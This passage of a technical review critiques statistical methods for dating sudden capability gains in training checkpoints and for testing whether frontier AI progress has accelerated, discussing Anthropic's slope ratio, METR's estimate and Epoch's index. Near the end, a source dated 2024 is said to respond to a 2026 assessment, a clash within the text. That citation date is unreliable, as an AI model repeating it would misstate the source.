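Its probability typically stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing differed between seeds at the same model size. Some small models never learned to copy the digits, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also gained abilities earlier on average.

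The proposed mechanism involves attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier word. To copy a string, one head has to attend to the previous symbol and another has to locate where that symbol occurred before. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance.

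They chose these heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery probably looks somewhat stronger than it would on new prompts. But experiments with small models on artificial tasks support the same explanation. On one task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct pattern.

The point in training when an ability appeared is less certain than the finding that it appeared abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues located that point with a binary search, which assumes that a model never loses the correct answer after first getting it. They report that this held in their data. However, Nishida and colleagues found that many benchmark answers keep switching between right and wrong, and on such questions a binary search could return a later switch from wrong to right instead of the first.

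#### What this means for a gradual trend

Different prompts for the same task also emerged at different times. Many abrupt gains can add up to a gradual rise in a benchmark score. Suppose 100 of the 400 questions in the running example each change from wrong to right once, spread evenly over ten checkpoints. The score then rises by 2.5 points per checkpoint, or about 0.1 log-odds near 50%. A trend with a slope would fit this well, even though no single ability improved gradually. Gradual drift is therefore a more plausible assumption for a broad benchmark than for a narrow one whose questions all depend on the same few attention heads.

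On a narrow benchmark, the random walk has no good setting for Q. The running example's value of 0.0025 flattens jumps. If capability jumps once by one log-odds and is otherwise constant, the mean squared step of the true path over the run gives Q = 1/19 ≈ 0.053. At that value, the smoother's estimate for each checkpoint puts about 75% of the weight on that checkpoint's own score, which leaves most of the noise in the flat stretches. Heavy-tailed process noise suits this pattern better.

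Averaging over seeds creates a different problem, because it can make abrupt gains look gradual. If ten runs each jump by one log-odds unit, each at a different one of ten consecutive checkpoints, their average rises by 0.1 per checkpoint, even though no single run rose gradually. To measure how abrupt the gains are, an analyst should smooth each run separately or use a joint model in which each run has its own jump time.

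Comparing recipes using one run of each is also unreliable for abilities that models acquire with only some random seeds. If 60% of seeds produce a model with the ability by the end of training, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of two runs of the same recipe will do so.

### Change points in grammar scores

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for the point in training when a model begins to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained one model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on BLiMP's 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. They measured the gap in log-perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a sentence less well. They added up the perplexities before taking the logarithm, so a few sentences with very high perplexity can dominate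 the result.

For 24 of the 67 contrasts, the average gap favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. This result doesn't depend on any change-point method, although it comes from a single run.

To date the separation, they calculated for every checkpoint t

C_t = | average gap after t − average gap up to t |

and chose the checkpoint with the largest value. They call this the CUSUM method. It has two weaknesses as a way of finding an abrupt change:

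- **Steady drift.** If the gap grows by the same amount d at each of T checkpoints, C_t equals Td/2 wherever the series is split. Noise alone then decides which checkpoint wins.
- **Unequal noise.** An average of a few values is noisier than an average of many. With 20 checkpoints and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.75σ for a split after the second checkpoint and 0.45σ for one in the middle. On a flat or steadily drifting series, the largest value therefore tends to fall near an end.

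The usual remedy is to divide each difference by its standard deviation before comparing them.

The published dates are consistent with this concern. Eighteen of the 67 fall at step 350, the second checkpoint, and eight fall at step 28,000 or later in a run of 30,800 steps. Some of the early dates may be right, because models change quickly at the start of training.

Manna and colleagues used a second method, from the ruptures software package, to split a series into segments that are each as uniform as possible. The two methods often give very different results.

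| Type of contrast | CUSUM date, step | Ruptures date, step |
|---|---|---|
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Questions out of complex noun phrases | 28,000 | 9,750 |
| Questions out of wh-clauses | 350 | 9,750 |
| Superlative quantifiers, second set | 24,000 | 4,900 |

All 67 ruptures dates fall on just five checkpoints, between steps 3,450 and 9,750, perhaps because the search considered only some of the checkpoints.

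Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical phase of structure formation culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but only two of the 67 CUSUM dates lie in that range. The averages for two of their three groups, 5,542 and 7,351, fall in or near it only because they mix very early dates with very late ones. The ruptures dates fit the claim better, but they chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the groups more clearly. Choosing a method for this reason makes the differences between groups look stronger.

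A statistical test found that the CUSUM dates differed between groups (p = 0.0006). This is weak support because the groups and the dates come from the same curves. A contrast that is wrong early in training and right late in training will tend to have a late change point almost by definition. The test also assumes the 67 contrasts are independent, although a single disturbance in the weights could move many of them together. The main analysis doesn't model evaluation noise or estimate a false alarm rate. Since CUSUM always returns the largest difference, it would report a date even for pure noise.

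### A change point in one Pythia model but not another

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) searched only two series. To calculate each value, Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from every layer of a checkpoint, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across the layers. The index is the steepness of that curve, which describes how suddenly information becomes readable from one layer to the next, so a change in the index isn't necessarily a change in capability.

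The change-point method, PELT, finds the breaks that minimise the misfit within segments plus a penalty for each break. Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, it found one break, at training step 256. The average index was 39.6 before the break and 66.0 after. In Pythia-1.4B it found none, although the index reached about 291 early in training, fell to near zero at step 4,000 and then stayed low.

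That fall is much larger than the rise in the smaller model. The larger model's series is also extremely volatile, so a change point is detected only if it greatly reduces the misfit. Rahbar attributes the extreme values to unstable curve fits. In the main comparison of finished models, 23% of fits hit the maximum allowed steepness of 300. The failure to detect a change point is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed in the 1.4B model.

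The break in the 410M model is hard to assess for a related reason. Rahbar calculated bootstrap intervals for the steepness values, but PELT used only the point estimates. Rahbar calls the change point significant but reports no false alarm rate. Rahbar had also predicted a break around step 2,000, when the model was expected to learn to copy from earlier text, but PELT found it at a different step. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels gave much lower steepness values, which supports the index itself. Running PELT on simulated series that contain no break would be the equivalent check for the change point.

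### Forecasting when an ability will appear

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied when models become able to copy from earlier text. Copying needs an attention head that attends to the previous word, and this head usually forms first. Howe used its formation as an alarm and tried to predict how much later copying would appear. Howe also estimated the false alarm rate directly, by training models that could not learn to copy.

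The first experiment used 30 two-layer models that were trained on an artificial language and differed only in their seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The models acquired the ability in almost the same order as their alarms came, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The gradual improvement in copying before the sharp rise gave no information about when the rise would come.

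Howe computed the intervals with split-conformal prediction, which measures forecast errors on one set of runs and makes the interval wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. The method requires no model of the errors, but its guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Howe used 15 seeds for calibration and the other 15 for testing. The resulting interval was 300 steps wide, while the 30 events were spread over 1,750 steps.

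Howe then fixed the rule in a public repository before training new models under changed conditions.

| Test | What changed | Forecast interval | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | only the seed | alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | wider model, less repetition in the text | same | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | a new artificial language | same | 9 of 10 |
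| Third blind test | a new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The rule changed before the third blind test because a fixed delay did not hold across training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84%. The new interval, however, is more than four times as wide as the old one. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500.

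The blind tests covered 24 of 25 events. If these were independent, true coverage could be from about 80% to nearly 100%, so the result is compatible with the stated 90% but doesn't confirm it closely. Seeds within a test also share their settings, and the tests included only three new settings, so they provide little evidence about how the rule would perform under a fourth.

#### The false alarm tests

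Howe prevented the ability from forming either by removing all repetition from the training text or by using one-layer models, which can't build the necessary circuit. The alarm never went off in these blocked runs with the original language. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous word is useful for its own sake, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

The fix was to raise the alarm only when the head and some early success at copying were both present at the same checkpoint. This combined alarm had no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and in the runs where the ability could form, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

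Using the appropriate alarm for each language, Howe found no false alarms in 33 independent blocked runs. This rules out a false-alarm rate above about 9% with 95% confidence, and "certified" in the paper's title is subject to that limit. The bound also applies only to the kinds of blocked runs that Howe built, as the first alarm's failure on one language shows.

These results cover one ability with a known precursor, in very small models. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor and that developers of the largest models have neither many seeds nor blocked runs. The advance registration was in Howe's own repository, without a third party. But Howe also reports the predictions that failed, including a warning signal that looked promising in an earlier experiment but failed a planned confirmation test.

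The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show small differences in when copying appears. In five training runs of three model sizes, copying appeared at the same saved checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint was at half that number of tokens, while the slowest of Howe's 30 seeds took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, so differences of that size can easily fall between two checkpoints. The Pythia result therefore doesn't contradict the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found.

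In the smallest Pythia model, the copying circuit later weakened, and its score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. A learning curve that can only rise would therefore not fit every run.

A state-space model fitted only to benchmark scores may give little warning of an abrupt gain. If it treats capability as a random walk, its forecast stays flat until the scores rise. An analyst with access to the weights could add the precursor as a second series of observations, with an equation linking it to later capability, but would need enough earlier runs to estimate that link.

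### Earlier latent-state models and the missing test

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, described training with hidden Markov models, which are state-space models whose hidden state can take only a few values. At each checkpoint, the observations were 14 summaries of the weights, such as their average size and variance. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state and estimates the probability of moving from one state to another. It uses the same kind of finite sums as a grid filter, but over a handful of learned states instead of hundreds of fixed capability values.

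Hu and colleagues found that forty small models learning modular addition took several routes through the states, and that longer routes were associated with slower learning. Forty image classifiers all followed the same route, but they became more sensitive to the random seed when two components that stabilise training were removed.

Such a model can represent abrupt transitions naturally because its state changes in jumps. But its states are phases of the weights rather than levels of capability, so it doesn't measure how much the model being trained has improved. Hu and colleagues also standardise each summary using its average and spread over up to 1,000 checkpoints of the same run, which suits finished runs better than runs in progress.

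A literature search found no published study that fits a nonlinear state-space smoother to the benchmark scores of language-model checkpoints and checks the coverage of its intervals. Duncun and colleagues use a closely related filter, but to choose training problems rather than to date changes in a benchmark trend. It is therefore unknown how well the intervals would perform on real runs.

Data for a first test already exist. Heineman and colleagues released the 20 models they used to measure noise, with scores at about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints. A filter could forecast nearly all of these scores from earlier ones in the same run. If its state-space model is right, about 160 scores should fall outside its 95% forecast intervals.

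## How reliable are tests for a faster trend across model releases?

Analysts also look for changes of slope across successive model releases, which form a much sparser series than training checkpoints. Like a checkpoint, each release gives a noisy measurement of a hidden trend, but a company may release only half a dozen models a year, at irregular dates. Successive models also differ in size and training method, so a gain may be specific to one model rather than part of the trend. Analysts usually keep only the models that set a record, so measurement error affects which models they include.

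Company policies now depend on this slope. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause.

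### One scale for models and benchmarks

No single benchmark covers enough releases to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and benchmarks on a common scale. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and α_b controls how steeply the score rises. This is the two-parameter curve of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would get twice the weight, although the data would contain nothing new.

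Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares. They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force a steady trend, but the capability of record-setting models still rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated and rescaled version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

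### False alarms in simulation

To detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the record-setting models and estimate the date of the bend from the data. They count an acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

They tested this on simulated histories. In a typical history, 600 models appear over ten years, each with a random capability error of 0.05 units, or about five weeks of progress. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the test detected that the rate had doubled within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

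When the simulated rate never changed, the test still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An analyst who had put the chance at 20% would then raise it to about 40%.

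The quick detection and the frequent false alarms probably have the same cause. The test compares two slopes without using their standard errors, and a bend near the end of the series leaves few points for estimating the later slope. This might also explain why fourfold and eightfold accelerations were hardly easier to detect than a doubling, which surprised Ho and colleagues. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

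On real data, the method put the bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before it to 0.689 after, a ratio of about 1.95, just under the threshold of 2. This narrow miss means little, because a precise and unbiased estimate of a true doubling would fall below 2 half the time. Ho and colleagues note that growth in another measure, the length of the tasks models can complete, also sped up in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75.

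### Anthropic's slope ratio

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a document on the model's testing published with its announcement, Anthropic applied a version of this method to its own models. Its index, AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic used only its record-setting models and placed the bend in the trend line at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the bend's position.

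This wide range is unsurprising because, with the bend at the model just before Mythos Preview, the later slope depends on a single gain. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and a company releases models two months apart, so the expected gain is 2.5 points. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the gain has a standard error of 2.8, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds 2 by chance in 19% of cases.

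Anthropic's error bars for the scores come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars are probably too short if the benchmarks stand for a larger set that Anthropic could have used. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so they resemble each other. For a plain average of N benchmarks with variance s², the variance across such refits is

(s²/N) × (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25 s²/N

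compared with s²/N for a fresh draw of N benchmarks. The bars would then be half as long as they should be. The index is not a plain average, so the factor is only a guide. Anthropic already describes the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large.

They are large partly because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model, which is the saturation problem again. The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these are because few models score well on them yet.

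A newly released model could therefore look unusual at first and ordinary later. To test for this, Anthropic refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, and checked whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. This walk-forward check is a good idea, but Anthropic doesn't report the share of past releases that triggered an alarm. That share would have been a useful false alarm rate, though an imprecise one because there are so few past releases.

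### METR's estimate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data over eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

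That last estimate lies outside the 95% interval, so the interval reflects the error within one analysis but leaves out much of the uncertainty about which analysis to use. METR suggested that the ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

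The judgement also rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2. The chance that it is above 2 is about 56% if we treat the interval as a normal distribution on a log scale, and about 37% if we centre the same distribution on the estimate of 1.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related dispute. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, yet it would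 decide the result under a rule with a sharp threshold.

### A jump or a faster slope

Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump rather than the start of faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could support this reading, though he doubted it. He argues that internal models rule it out, and reports that the estimated ratio rose from about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model to about 1.9 when they were added.

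A jump combined with a faster trend is harder to exclude. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Two of the internal models share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which dprkay takes as a sign that they are checkpoints of the same pretrained models. If so, their errors are not independent, and the internal models add less information than they appear to.

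A jump at the end of a series looks like a steep slope. In the example with 15 points a year and two months between releases, suppose the newest model gains 7.5 points instead of the expected 2.5. Measured from the previous model, progress is three times as fast as before. If the old rate then resumes, the gain over a full year, including the jump, is 20 points, and the ratio is only 1.33. We should therefore expect a ratio calculated soon after an unusually good model to fall.

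The next table shows how long it takes to detect a true doubling of the trend from 15 to 30 points a year. It assumes two years of releases at two-month intervals before the change, independent errors, a known date for the change, and a test at the 5% level. The columns that allow for a jump use separate lines fitted before and after that date.

| Months since the rate doubled | Error of 2 points, no jump | Error of 2 points, jump allowed | Error of 4 points, no jump | Error of 4 points, jump allowed |
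|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | cannot be estimated | 8% | cannot be estimated |
| 4 | 58% | 14% | 19% | 7% |
| 8 | 99% | 79% | 59% | 28% |
| 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 89% | 70% |

For a single company, two to three months is therefore too little time to establish a doubling at an ordinary false alarm rate. A year can be enough if the errors are as small and independent as assumed. It would take longer if the date of the change were unknown or if the test were repeated as new models appeared.

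### Eight curves on four measures

A test with one bend also assumes that progress was linear on both sides of the bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks.

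Epoch AI judged each curve by its forecasts. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error over the next six months, added one observation and repeated. This is better than comparing how closely the curves match the data they were fitted to, since a more flexible curve always has an advantage there.

On the first three measures, progress sped up rather than following a single straight line. Fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another to other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the data don't establish the shape of the acceleration. The agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the mathematics index uses benchmarks that also feed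 into the ECI and many of the same models appear in all three.

On WeirdML, a single line gave the best forecasts. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

Epoch AI looked for curves that were close to the best by dropping one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days, and checking whether another curve won. It calls this approximate and not a formal statistical test. Removing one point changes very little. With 20 independent observations, the averages from dropping each one in turn have a standard deviation only about a quarter of the standard error of the full average. The check can therefore miss curves that would often win on a fresh set of releases.

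The conclusions held under four ways of choosing the models, including one that used all the main numbered releases of three companies instead of only the record-setters. Selection is therefore less likely to have caused the result. A later release is also consistent with the conclusions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

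### What a state-space model would change

A state-space model for releases could use the equation

y_i = x(t_i) + g_i + e_i

where y_i is the index score of release i, and x(t) is now the capability a company can reach at date t. The term g_i covers lasting differences between models, such as size, and e_i is the measurement error with its own variance R_i. A local linear trend for x lets the rate of progress drift. The model handles irregular dates in the same way as unevenly spaced checkpoints.

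A filter that accounts for each score's measurement error would give less weight to uncertain scores. Epoch AI's curve comparison weighted every point equally, although the newest model often has the least certain score and, because it comes last, the most influence on the slope. Suppose the filter's prediction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the model has no lasting offset, and its score is 5 points above the prediction. The estimate rises by 3.2 points if the measurement error is 1.5 points, but by only 1 point if the error is 4.

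The scores of different models also share errors because they depend on the same estimated benchmark difficulties. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry describes a change to the ECI that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. An analyst could take the variances and correlations of the errors from this kind of Bayesian fit.

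The date of the bend would become another unknown. Each possible date τ gets a weight

p(τ | scores) ∝ p(τ) × L(τ)

where p(τ) is its prior probability and L(τ) is the likelihood of the scores if the bend was there. The analyst then averages the slope ratios with these weights. If the bends that gave Anthropic 1.86 and 4.3 were the only candidates and equally probable, the average would be 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2 from the date alone. "No bend" should also be a candidate, which would lower the false alarm rate.

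Correcting for record-setting takes more care. If M is the current record, and a filter predicts a score with mean m and variance F, the likelihood of a score that we see only because it beat the record is

normal density of y / Φ((m − M)/√F)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. For a prediction 2.5 points above the record with a standard deviation of 2.8, new records come in about 0.9 points above the prediction on average, even when the model is right. An ordinary filter would treat this as progress.

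A constant bias raises the level of the trend but not its slope. The slope changes when companies release models more often, because the bias grows with the number of models being compared. If equally capable models have errors of 2 points, the highest score is on average 1.1 points too high among two models and 2.3 points too high among five. Moving from two models to five therefore adds 1.2 points of bias, or about a month of progress. If this happened over a year, it would raise the measured slope by about 8%, far short of a doubling, but over two months it could raise the slope by nearly half.

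It is better to fit all the releases than to fit only those that set records and correct for the missing ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, so a record-only fit would drop it. But releases that fall below a record help show whether the record was a one-off. If Opus and Mythos belong to different size classes, as dprkay's chart assumes, each class needs its own offset. With only a few models in a class, there may be too few scores to distinguish that offset from a jump in the trend.

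### What it would leave open

Better filtering can't make up for an unrepresentative set of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues refitted their index on random subsets of the benchmarks, the frontier's slope mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, but this test can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies can use those checks in training. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

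Using pretraining loss, the error in predicting text during the first stage of training, to measure capability avoids having to choose benchmarks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses it as a basis for shared limits on new models. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning among the likely reasons for the 2024 acceleration.

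As with checkpoints, a claim that the rate of progress doubled depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as their S-shaped link, so the data don't settle which scale to use.

A trend also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the bend before Mythos Preview to human research, based mainly on interviews with the people involved. Its staff estimated that the model multiplied their productivity by about four, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Cotra makes different assumptions about computing power and diminishing returns, and estimates that it would take a researcher speed-up of about ten times in total. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by late 2026, though probably less at its start. Lorica (2026) adds in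 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's later speedup could be a delayed effect of the same training method. A state-space model with a separate slope for each company could estimate when each trend steepened and the uncertainty in those dates. Distinguishing late adoption of reasoning training from research sped up by AI would require evidence from outside the scores, such as records of how each company trained its models.
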